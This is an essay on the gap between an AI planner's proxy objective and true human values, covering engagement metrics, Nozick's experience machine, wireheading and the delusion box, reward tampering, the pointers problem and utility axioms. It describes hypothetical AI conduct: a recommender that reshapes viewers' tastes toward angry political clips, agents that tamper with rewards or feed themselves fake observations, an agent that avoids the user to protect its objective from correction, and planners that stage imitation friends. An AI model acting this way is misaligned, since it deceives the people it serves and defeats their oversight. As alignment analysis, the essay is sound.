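Companies that recommend videos or articles can count clicks, minutes and return visits, which are together called engagement. Engagement tends to rise with interest, because people stay with what absorbs them, but it can also move in the opposite direction. If one lecture makes a proof clear in ten minutes and another takes fifty, the viewer learns the same amount from both, but the slower lecture produces five times the viewing time. People also keep watching a story that withholds its ending, and keep playing a slot machine because its results are unpredictable, much as a curiosity-driven agent gets stuck watching a noisy TV. Minutes spent therefore reflect compulsion, habit and confusion as well as interest.

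A more serious problem appears when the planner looks far ahead. Interest depends on both the thing and the person, so a planner can raise it by changing either. Suppose a viewer watches cookery videos for 30 minutes a day. Angry political clips would hold the viewer for only 20 minutes on the first day, but each day of watching them adds a minute to the next day's viewing, up to 60 minutes. A recommender that maximises one day's minutes chooses cookery every day and collects 10,950 minutes in a year, while one that maximises the year's total chooses the clips and collects 21,080. The second recommender needs no concept of manipulation to do this, because its choices affect the viewer's future tastes and this change in tastes raises U.

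A ban on changing tastes would rule out too much, since a course on twelve-tone music also changes tastes, and people pay for such courses. If the planner may only serve the tastes people have today, it can't teach them to enjoy anything new. If it counts whatever tastes they end up with, it scores highest by making them easy to please. People distinguish education from habit-forming partly by how the change came about, which a count of minutes doesn't record.

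The most extreme case is to remove boredom itself. *Against Against Boredom*, a reply to another forum post that had considered doing this, gives a toy theory of why it would be wrong. In the theory, an agent tries to maximise the number of future situations it can reach. It feels a reward equal to the latest change in that number, plus a constant c. When the agent gets stuck and the number stops changing, it feels only c. In humans c seems to be negative, so being stuck hurts and people look for a way out. Editing c to be positive would make them blissful without making them any less stuck.

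The argument works only if people value something besides the feeling. A hedonist would say that the feeling is what matters, and the essay, which calls its own theory a toy, does little to change a hedonist's mind. It adds a more practical reason, that contented people would stop growing. In the discussion below the essay, the original poster replied that further growth may eventually bring so little that maximal pleasure is worth more. Another commenter said that people can avoid pain without removing it, and could likewise leave boredom alone and fill the world with interesting things. That is a good plan for a person, but a planner that maximises reported interest would take whichever route needed less effort, and editing one constant might need very little.

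### Would any capable agent get bored?

If every capable agent acquired boredom for its own purposes, designers could leave it out of the objective. One of Yudkowsky's commenters argues that they would. An agent searches a space badly if it stays too long in one part, so anything that pursues goals efficiently will tend to move on. On this view, human boredom is evolution's approximation to a universal rule of good search, and people rarely tire of food or sex because those never stop being useful.

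Yudkowsky anticipated the argument. He expects a maximiser to explore only while exploring is worth the effort. His example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which puts less effort into finding better ways to make them as the improvements get smaller.

The planner stops exploring when the expected gain from trying something new no longer exceeds the expected loss. Suppose a concert is worth 10 to the planner, and an untried activity has a 5% chance of being worth 12 and is otherwise worth 6. Trying the activity gives 6.3 on average, which is 3.7 less than a concert. If it turns out to be worth 12, every later evening gains 2, so the expected gain is 0.1 per remaining evening. The trial is worthwhile if more than 37 evenings remain. With six evenings, the planner should never try anything new. With a thousand, it should try the activity, but once the promising options are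 gone and the chance of a 12 has dropped to one in a thousand, it would need about 2,000 further evenings to justify a trial.

A very long future doesn't preserve variety. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that, for a fixed set of options with uncertain payoffs, the number of times the best rules try inferior options grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles those trials, so their share of all rounds falls to about one five-hundredth of what it was.

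The theorem assumes that the options stay the same. But restaurants close, rivals invent things and tastes drift, so an agent has reason to keep exploring. This is the best argument for the commenter's view, and it probably applies to any AI system people will build soon. It is weaker for a system with enough control to stop the changes that inconvenience it.

Schmidhuber grants that a sufficiently general learner would discover curiosity by itself to the extent that curiosity helps. He wants to build it into machines only to save the enormous computation of discovering it from scratch. He also assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks. He and Yudkowsky can therefore agree that exploration is useful, but they disagree about whether people want novelty only because it is useful. The test is what somebody would choose after learning that no better experience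 remained to be found. Many people would still not want to repeat the best one forever. Yudkowsky compares this to sex with birth control, which people enjoy although it no longer serves the purpose for which the desire evolved.

Even if the system explores constantly, the people it serves may not experience anything new. Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation of aliens who all spend every day replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting video game, while unconscious machines constantly search for a better one.

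### Interest as a by-product

The philosopher Jon Elster argues in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that some states are essentially by-products, which come about only through actions people take for other reasons. For example, trying to sleep keeps an insomniac awake, and a guest can't be spontaneous by working hard at it. Elster accepts that indirect methods can work, such as reading a dull book at bedtime, but holds that aiming directly at such a state prevents it.

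Interest seems to be partly like this. A listener who keeps checking whether the concert is interesting has less attention left for the music, and the people most absorbed in a problem usually want the answer rather than the absorption. But people also buy concert tickets because they expect to be interested, and they often are. Schmidhuber's programs aim directly at learning progress, and this does not harm them. The obstacle is therefore probably the checking, which takes human attention away from the music and isn't involved in choosing a concert in advance.

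A planner that acts for someone else avoids this obstacle. Friends can throw a person a surprise party that the person couldn't throw for themselves, and a parent can get a child to sleep by means that would never work on the parent. So the planner can aim directly at the person's interest, provided the person can forget about the planner and attend to the concert.

Some by-products depend on the other party's motives. Compliments please less when the person giving them is obviously trying to please. Interest can also depend on motives, because much of it comes from caring how something turns out. A planner that wanted only to keep an amateur astronomer absorbed could add a faint fake object to the telescope's images every few weeks, each just hard enough to find. The astronomer would be fascinated until they found out, and would then probably lose interest in all the objects, including any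 real ones.

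## Why realness cannot be read off experience

If the astronomer never found out about the fake objects, every night at the telescope would feel the same as it would with real ones. Many people would still think something had gone wrong. They would think the same of a dinner where perfect imitations had replaced someone's friends, even if that person enjoyed it just as much. A score for realness therefore has to depend on something other than how the experience feels.

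### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while actually floating in a tank. The person chooses the experiences in advance from a large library, and once inside doesn't know that they are artificial. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. In the 1974 version the person comes out every two years to choose again, while in a version from 1989 the choice is for life. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

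1. If only experiences matter to us, we have no reason to turn down a life with better experiences.
2. The machine offers better experiences than ordinary life.
3. So if only experiences matter to us, we have no reason to turn down the machine.
4. We do have a reason to turn it down.
5. So something besides experience matters to us.

The main target is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Nozick stipulates the second premise, so the dispute is mostly about the fourth, and the evidence for it is that people refuse the machine. But wanting something doesn't make it good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation: many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for them. A planner needs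 only the weaker claim that people care about reality, because V reflects what people value, whether or not they are right to value it. Nozick made the stronger claim that a connection with reality matters whether or not anybody desires it.

### What "real" might mean

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing. People want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but somebody who has spent years in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that people didn't make. In 1989 he added that they want to share this reality with others.

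His further examples show that one of these wants can be met without the others. A "result machine" would produce in the world any result the person would have produced. The novel then exists and has readers, but the person didn't write it. He also imagines a machine that gives everybody the same illusion, with each person's part matching the others'. Friends in such a machine could talk about a sunset that none of them was seeing. Nozick finds this less objectionable than being alone in an illusion, but still objectionable. In another case, which involves no machine, the people around a man are real but only pretend to be his friends, praising his work to his face and snickering behind his back.

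When the person gives dinner with friends a 9, the score might be for cooking the meal, for the friends' company or for the evening out. These usually come together, and the person has never had to say which mattered. But the person could instead see the friends on a video call, without sharing a table, or share a table with actors hired to play them. A designer who wants to add a term for realness has to decide how much each loss matters.

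### What people choose when asked

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking undergraduates whether they would like to leave the machine. He asked them to imagine that a man comes to the door one Saturday and explains that, because of a mix-up, their whole life so far has been a computer program. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told one group nothing about their real life, another that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

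Weijers, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), tested Nozick's question and several variations on first-year marketing and philosophy students. In one variation, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all of his best experiences there. Boris must choose where to spend the rest of his life, and will then forget having chosen. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Rowland, in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), asked people recruited online a similar question, but made the two lives equally happy.

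| Situation | Researcher | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine, or stay in reality | Weijers | 79 | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an undescribed life | De Brigard | 24 | 54% |
| Leave the machine for a prison | De Brigard | 24 | 13% |
| Leave the machine for Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with a more enjoyable life in the machine | Weijers | 77 | 45% |
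| Boris, with equally happy lives | Rowland | 81 | 90% |

De Brigard explains his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. If people refused the machine only because they valued reality, about as many should choose reality from inside the machine as from outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports his explanation by comparing the large majority who refuse to plug in with the 13% who would leave. But those 13% would be leaving for a prison, and Nozick asked readers to set aside comparisons with very bad alternatives. A fairer comparison uses the 54% who would leave for an undescribed life. That is still far below the 84% who refused to plug in, though the two figures come from different groups of students. But status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, because on its own it would have kept most students in the machine.

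De Brigard then told another group that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59% wanted to stay. When Basil Smith asked a similar question of a more varied sample in two countries, 71% wanted to stay. Smith does not think this shows a bias, because people who leave the machine lose everyone they know and every familiar place, and it is reasonable to want to keep these.

Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, also shows how much status quo bias could explain the change in his results. Only 16% of his students would enter Nozick's machine, but 55% recommended it to Boris, a stranger who already spends half his time in the machine. Of this rise of about 40 points, 16 came from removing distractions from the story, 12 from choosing for a stranger and 12 from Boris's existing time in the machine. Choosing for a stranger was partly meant to weaken status quo bias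 too, so the bias might account for 12 to 24 points, about as much as the distractions. Among the students who refused Nozick's machine, a third gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of philosophers who chose reality misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

### People, pills and equal lives

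To find out whether relationships explain the refusals, Weijers asked 140 Americans about a machine in which they would meet only simulated people, and 42% thought accepting would be best for them. He then told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already entered their own machines and could no longer be contacted, and 68% accepted. He concludes that people matter more than reality. However, some of the effect may come from loneliness, because the second story also makes life outside the machine much less pleasant, and a hedonist would expect that to increase acceptance.

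In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with pills. In their study, 29% of participants said they would plug into the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. Pills seem less strange than a tank, which could explain some of the difference. But someone who takes a pill also stays in the world and keeps acting in it, so the results fit Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine rather well.

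De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still favours the explanation from bias, and adds that people may refuse because they dislike risk. He also notes that users find meaning and fulfilment in virtual environments such as Second Life. This is good evidence that people can do without a physical place, but much weaker evidence that they would accept imitation friends, because the other users of Second Life are real people.

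Nine in ten of Rowland's participants chose reality when happiness was equal, which looks like the strongest support for Nozick. The result shows that few people are certain reality is worthless, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it. Choosing reality in this version didn't require giving up any pleasure, so somebody who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life for Boris, because it might be better and can't be worse. A weaker objection is that Rowland offered no option for saying that the two lives were equally good. Everyone was asked to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference.

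The surveys suggest that many people give some weight to reality, that the weight varies a lot, and that the 84% refusal rate for Nozick's machine overstates how much people care about reality. A planner that made the same choice about such machines for everybody would overrule either the 42% who wanted to go in or the 58% who didn't.

### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can accept that people want contact with reality but deny that such contact is good for them in itself. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including this one. Learning the truth and keeping real friends usually make life more pleasant, so people come to want these things even when they bring no extra pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument requires pleasure to be behind every desire, and people who refuse to enter a machine that would give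 them a blissful life look like a counterexample. He would have to say that they are unconsciously seeking more pleasure even though they knowingly chose less of it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer another explanation of why readers prefer a real life to a life in a machine that feels the same. The person in the real life helps others, and the person in the machine doesn't. Readers may therefore prefer the real life because it is morally better, and mistake this for its being better for the person who lives it. This may well be right about some readers. Real friends also enjoy a dinner, for example, and they miss it if imitations take their place. But V can include moral value, so a planner that replaced the friends would still have made a mistake.

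A hedonist who denies that anything is lost has to say that the imitation is just as good as the dinner, provided the absent friends have an equally good evening elsewhere and nobody ever finds out. Some people will accept this, and they will think the argument below has a false premise.

### Two worlds with the same observations

Let w be a world and o(w) everything an observer in it will ever see, hear, feel or otherwise record. Any score based on observations is then a function f of o(w).

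1. In the world with the real dinner and the world with the perfect imitation, the observations are the same.
2. A function gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so f scores the two worlds equally.
3. V scores them differently, say 9 for the dinner and 3 for the imitation.
4. So no f ranks the two worlds as V does.

This holds no matter how complicated f is or how much data it was trained on. Adding the history of past evenings solved the problem for variety, but it doesn't help here because o(w) already contains that history.

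More observations help against imperfect imitations, but a perfect imitation passes every check by definition. For example, the person might phone a friend the next day and mention something that happened at dinner, and an imitation would have to have prepared for that. Each such check makes deception harder, which may be enough in practice.

In ordinary life, people who judge from experience whether their friends are real are rarely wrong, because imitation friends are rare. If 999 in 1,000 evenings that feel like dinner with friends are genuine, such an evening is worth 0.999 × 9 + 0.001 × 3, or about 8.99 on average, and a planner could reasonably use this as its score. But suppose the planner deducts 0.5 for the effort of arranging a real dinner, because friends are busy, and only 0.1 for an imitation. It then chooses the imitation every time, still scores each evening at 8.99 before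 the deduction, and delivers evenings worth 3. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, because the experience was good evidence of a real dinner only as long as nobody was producing it by other means.

The observer in this argument can be either the person or the planner. If the planner scores what the person experiences, it has a reason to build something like Nozick's experience machine. If it scores what its own sensors record, it doesn't need to give the person any experience at all. A hedonist can be content with the first planner but has as much reason as anyone to object to the second, because its sensors give only indirect evidence of the person's pleasure.

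### Wireheading and the delusion box

Wireheading means raising the reward signal or the measurement directly, without bringing about what it was meant to track. The name recalls 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains. The rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, and kept pressing it even when they needed food and sleep.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the delusion box, a device that lets an artificial agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. They argued that an agent seeking reward would use the box to show itself the highest reward, one seeking a certain observation would show itself that observation, and one seeking accurate predictions would show itself something easy to predict. Only an agent seeking knowledge would have reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world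 from observations it has chosen itself. Schmidhuber's reward for progress works in much the same way. But an agent that wants only knowledge has no particular reason to do other things people value, such as arranging a dinner.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two ways of interfering with a reward. An agent can change the function that computes the reward, or it can change the information that function receives, as the delusion box does. Suppose the planner gets its score from the person's phone, which recognises the sound of friends at dinner and awards 9. Even while the person sits alone at home, the planner could change the phone's program so that dinner is worth 9 million, or play the phone a recording of last month's dinner.

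Everitt and colleagues don't count it as tampering when an agent exploits a badly written reward without touching the process that produces it, as the boat circling for checkpoints did. Much of the reward hacking in current models is like this. Everitt and colleagues consider most current agents incapable of serious tampering, with the possible exception of social media algorithms that influence users' emotions to get more "likes".

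### How a reward function can be protected

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what, to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. An agent can gain reward by changing something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In the usual set-up, one such path runs through the state of the world, which is what designers want. If the agent can also alter the reward function, another path runs through that. The agent may have a reason to tamper with something if such a path runs through it, and has none if no path does.

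Their example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the program to give +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. The agent can also change these values itself by stepping on two other squares. An agent that maximises its recorded reward sets both values to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it records a reward of 3 at each step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

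One fix is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function. Normally the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function's settings at that time. The fix replaces Θₜ with Θₖ, the settings at the present time k, so the agent gains nothing by changing the settings later to produce higher rewards. Another fix treats the user's intended reward as constant but unknown, and the user's actions as evidence about it.

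| How the agent judges its plans | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will record | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, allowing for later changes to the function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if the function will never change | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
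| By the user's intended reward, which it tries to learn | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row does not try to raise its own reward, but it protects a mistaken objective from correction because it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, which is a loss by its current objective. The agent in the third row avoids this by planning as if it would go on wanting rocks. The agent in the last row welcomes correction, but might value information so highly that it forcefully interrogates the user. Its designers also have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction. All these results rest on assumptions about what can affect what, for instance that the reward function doesn't itself influence the world. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge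 that these assumptions will often hold only partly.

### Scoring the world instead of the observations

Fixing the reward function doesn't protect its input. Even if the planner judges by the phone's present program, a recording of last month's dinner still earns 9. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed to remedy the delusion box by defining the utility function on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. Everitt and colleagues call this a creative idea, but note that Hibbard's explanation of how it solves the problem covers only specific cases.

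With this repair, the planner predicts what each plan will bring about as well as what the phone will record. It predicts that playing the recording will produce the right sounds in an empty room, so the plan gets the score for an evening alone. The planner doesn't need to detect a perfect imitation, because it would arrange the imitation itself and its model already includes the difference between that and the real thing. People do much the same when they refuse Nozick's machine. They know they would be content once inside, but they judge the plan by what they know and want beforehand.

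If the planner learns its model from observations, the earlier argument applies to that learning too. Two models that predict the same observations fit the data equally well, even if one contains friends and the other contains only the sounds of friends. A learner can break the tie by preferring simpler models, which usually favours the model with friends, because friends explain the sounds and much else. This preference is reasonable, but the data don't guarantee that the simpler model is correct.

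### Pointing at friends, places and deeds

Even if the planner has an accurate model, its utility function still has to refer to the right part of that model. This is easy in the grid, because a programmer decided which number stands for a diamond. A model learned from data may have millions of internal quantities, none of them labelled "friend".

John Wentworth named this the pointers problem in 2020. He argues that people's values concern latent variables in their own models of the world, which are things they infer rather than observe directly. The person at dinner cares about friends, whose presence they infer from faces and voices. They don't care about the positions of atoms as such, even if a complete physical description would settle whether the friends were there. To pursue what the person values, a system has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to "friend" in the person's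 model.

Examples alone may not teach a system to distinguish real company from an imitation. Suppose designers show it 1,000 genuine dinners with friends and 1,000 evenings alone, all correctly labelled. "Friends are present" fits every label, but so does "the person believes that friends are present". The two differ only when somebody is deceived. If the system learns the second, it will build the imitation even though it scores states of the world, because a person's beliefs are also part of the world. The designers can add examples of imitations they have discovered, but "the designers would believe that friends are present" then fits all the labels too, and it fails for any imitation good enough to fool the designers.

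Actions are harder to refer to in a utility function than friends or places. With Nozick's result machine, the finished novel is the same whether the person or the machine wrote it. A description of the world afterwards might include every word of the novel but not who wrote it. The planner's model therefore has to record who did what, and the utility function has to refer to that record.

A correct pointer can also stop working when the agent's model improves. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. If an agent's utility function is defined on the states of an old model, and the agent adopts a new model with different states, the function no longer applies. De Blanc suggested translating between the models with the mapping that makes the old and new states change in the most similar ways, and he worked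 this out for small models with a finite number of states. But a perfect imitation of a friend behaves just as the friend does, so if the old model had only one state for "friend at the table", matching by behaviour would give the imitation the friend's score.

Some things people value may not exist. Someone might want to please the spirits of their ancestors, but an accurate model of the world might contain no spirits. The planner could then drop the goal, keep up the family's rituals, or try to satisfy whatever need lay behind them, and improving the model wouldn't determine which it should choose.

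Nobody has a general method for finding these references in a learned model, for checking that a system pursues them rather than people's beliefs about them, or for carrying them over into a better model. In a familiar situation, the planner can ask the person, who can probably say, for example, whether a video call counts as dinner with friends. But if it asks about a shared illusion, or about an exact copy of a friend who has died, the person may not have an answer yet, and their reply may depend on how the question is worded.

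## Whether there is a true utility function to approximate

If a planner asks whether a shared illusion counts as dinner with friends and the person has no answer, there may be no V for the planner's U to match. People who deny that human values fit into a utility function may mean that no function could represent those values, or that one exists but nobody can write it down. Chess is an example of the second case. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so an exact scoring function exists, but nobody knows the score of the opening position.

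Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that nobody could specify a complete utility function. A shopper may care about a product's safety, beauty, price, reliability and much else. Even with only 24 criteria, the shopper would have to score each product on all of them, weight the scores, and decide whether adding them up makes sense. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write V down, but V could still exist. Heylighen also cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought of reaching a goal as keeping many variables within acceptable limits rather than maximising one quantity. A utility function can express that too, by assigning 1 to every outcome within the limits and 0 to the rest.

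To show that V doesn't exist, one has to find values that no function can represent, or show that people's values are too indefinite to represent.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The standard argument that a utility function exists comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns preferences between gambles, and it has four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
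2. Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if the person prefers a concert to dinner and dinner to a walk, some gamble between the concert and the walk is exactly as good as dinner.
4. Independence: if the person prefers a concert to dinner, they also prefer a coin toss between a concert and a walk to a coin toss between dinner and a walk.

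A person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u.

The proof derives the numbers by assigning the concert a utility of 1 and the walk 0, then comparing dinner with a gamble between them. Dinner's utility is the chance of the concert that makes the gamble exactly as good as dinner. If that chance is 50%, dinner gets 0.5, which is equivalent to scoring the concert, dinner and the walk 10, 9 and 8. If it is only 4%, dinner gets 0.04, which is roughly equivalent to scores of 100, 5 and 1.

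These numbers have no common unit across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that two people could rank every gamble identically even if the options range from torment to bliss for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. The theorem therefore gives at most one function per person, and combining these into a single V for humanity would need a further rule.

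The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers a concert to dinner, dinner to a walk, and a walk to a concert. Starting with a concert ticket, they would pay £1 to swap it for a walk, £1 to swap the walk for dinner, and £1 to swap dinner for the concert. They end up with the same ticket and £3 less.

Independence conflicts with some ideas of fairness. A parent with one ticket and two equally deserving children may think tossing a coin is better than handing the ticket to either child. But the two possible outcomes have equal utility, so the toss has the same expected utility as giving the ticket to either child directly. The parent can restore independence by counting "won in a fair toss" as part of the outcome.

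### Completeness and small improvements

Many philosophers deny that rational people must have complete preferences. The philosopher Ruth Chang is the best-known defender of an argument based on small improvements. Suppose somebody is choosing between careers in law and graphic design.

1. They don't prefer either career to the other.
2. If the two careers were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other.
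3. A law career with an extra £500 a year is better than the original law career, but they still don't prefer it to design.
4. So the two careers aren't equally good.
5. So neither is better and they aren't equal, which violates completeness.

No pair of scores can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies the same test to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight, he would probably be just as torn.

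A set of utility functions can represent gaps in a person's preferences if one option counts as better than another only when every function scores it higher. For example, a person who cares about pay and creativity might find any weight on pay between 40% and 60% reasonable.

| Career | Pay | Creativity | Score if pay counts for 40% | Score if pay counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
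| Law | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Law with a small rise | 8.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Law with a huge rise | 12 | 4 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

The small rise improves law at every weight, but design is still better if pay has a weight of 40%. Only the huge rise makes law better than design at every weight.

A system that maximises one score needs one weight. At 45% it chooses design over the original law career, and at 55% it chooses law. Either weight agrees with all the person's preferences but adds one they don't have. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, describes forcing a ranking on such options as a distortion of value in itself.

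Some economists avoid gaps in people's preferences by defining preference as choice. A person who has to pick something then has complete preferences by definition, but they might choose differently if they faced the same choice again. This matters for language models, whose developers often ask raters to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that they can't compare the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look less than fully rational to a system that learns from their choices, because they may reverse themselves. A system has less reason to defer to people if it is too sure of what they want and considers them irrational.

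### Ignorance and vagueness

One reply is that one of the careers really is better, but the person doesn't know which. If law might be better or worse than design by the equivalent of £20,000 a year, an extra £500 wouldn't help them much in working out which is better. The small-improvement argument alone therefore can't rule out ignorance.

Wang answers that Sartre's student would still be torn if he knew exactly what he would achieve in the war and how his mother would fare without him. Chang gives the example of someone to whom neither a coffee nor a tea tastes better, and to whom a slightly more fragrant tea doesn't taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to say what this person doesn't know. Ignorance also doesn't explain the lack of a preference under expected utility theory. If someone's best estimate is that the careers are equally good, the £500 should decide their preference,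 however unsure they are. Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers still regard all hard choices as cases of ignorance, and doesn't try to refute them.

Another reply is that "better" is vague, much as "bald" is. Law is better on some ways of making the word precise, and design is better on others. Chang answers in *Human in the Loop!* that people may settle a vague case arbitrarily, such as by tossing a coin, but that the options in a hard choice never justify a coin toss. Wang's example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona suggests that this is too strong, because the choice can be hard in Chang's sense and tossing a coin still seems fine. If people object to tossing a coin over whether to have children, the reason may be how much is at stake rather than how the options compare.

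Whether more information would help a designer depends on why some choices are hard. If the cause is ignorance, the true utility function V exists and further research could reveal it. If the cause is vagueness, or parity as Chang describes it, many functions represent the person equally well and no amount of data will single one out.

### Chang's proposal for AI design

Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk by Chang, who argued that AI designers make two mistakes about values. One is to assume that a system can achieve something valuable in many circumstances by pursuing a proxy that isn't itself a value. For example, a hiring program might look for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff. Chang instead wants small, specialised systems that mostly work with facts about value. It isn't clear that this escapes Goodhart's law, because the systems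 would presumably get those facts from people's judgements, and reward models trained on such judgements can also fail under heavy optimisation.

The other mistake is to assume that if two options aren't equal, one must be better. Chang holds that options can also be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, but neither is better and they aren't equal. She thinks machines should recognise such cases and hand them to people, who can then either commit to an option or drift into it. If Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par as partners for someone, committing to a life with Harry makes him the best partner for that person, while drifting into a relationship with him doesn't. On this view, a machine can't replace the commitment by predicting it, because Harry isn't the best partner until the person actually commits.

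*The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's one-year project to build this into toy models. If two job candidates are on a par, the system alerts the hiring committee. The committee decides what matters most, and its decision changes how the system judges later candidates.

The system first has to recognise a hard choice, and Wang argues that current AI agents can't. If they add up weighted objectives, they always find a winner or a tie. They can instead list every option unless another is better on one objective and no worse on the rest, but this list includes too much. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, since the cake is better in one respect. A range of weights, as in the career example, would exclude the cake, but somebody has to set the range. Wang also thinks asking a person won't work in many settings. A self-driving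 car, for instance, weighs safety against comfort and progress at every time step.

### Continuity and values that outrank others

Continuity fails if one value has absolute priority over another. Suppose somebody ranks evenings first by whether a child gets hurt, and only then by how enjoyable they are. This is called a lexical ranking, because dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. The person won't accept any chance of a child getting hurt, however small, to go to a concert they would enjoy more than dinner.

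No ordinary utility function gives this result. If the concert is worth 10, dinner 9 and an accident −K, a concert with a chance p of an accident has an expected utility of 10(1 − p) − Kp, which is more than 9 whenever p is below 1/(10 + K). If K is a million, the person should accept a risk of one in two million. A larger K lowers the acceptable risk, but never to zero.

Even without gambles, some lexical rankings can't be represented by a utility function. Suppose safety can take any value between 0 and 1, and at each level of safety an evening is either fun or dull. A utility function would have to leave a gap between the fun and the dull evening at every level, and these gaps couldn't overlap. Each gap would contain a different fraction, but there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such function exists. But if there are only finitely many outcomes and no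 gambles, numbering the outcomes from worst to best gives a utility function.

One can still represent a lexical ranking by giving each option two numbers and comparing the second numbers only when the first are tied. Benavoli and colleagues propose this for an AI system that must obey an instruction to shut down. If the system adds the value of obeying to the value of its task, a valuable enough task outweighs the instruction. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so no task can outweigh it.

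Giving safety absolute priority would rule out many ordinary activities. Driving to a concert carries a tiny risk of hitting a child, so the person with the lexical ranking would have to stay at home if that were even slightly safer. Almost every action changes some risk, so enjoyment would hardly ever affect a decision. Most people drive to concerts, which suggests that they give safety a very large but finite weight. Completeness is therefore the more serious problem for V, because people face hard choices all the time.

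### Coherence is not enough

Even if a person's preferences satisfied all four axioms, the theorem wouldn't help anybody choose a good U. Neth argues that obeying the axioms guarantees only coherence, so an AI system could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone. He is responding to the suggestion that nobody needs to construct a proxy because anyone who obeys the axioms automatically has a utility function.

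The planner that fills six evenings with concerts is also coherent. Somebody has to find out what a person prefers before the theorem can turn those preferences into numbers.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

What people do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. A chess player who loses may have played badly while trying to win, or played well while trying to lose to a child. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how far this problem extends. Suppose somebody goes to a concert every Friday. At least three explanations fit:

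- The person wants to go to concerts and chooses perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid concerts and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.
- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

Watching a person for longer doesn't help, because one can construct explanations of these three kinds for any behaviour. For instance, one can always suppose that the person wants to do exactly what they do.

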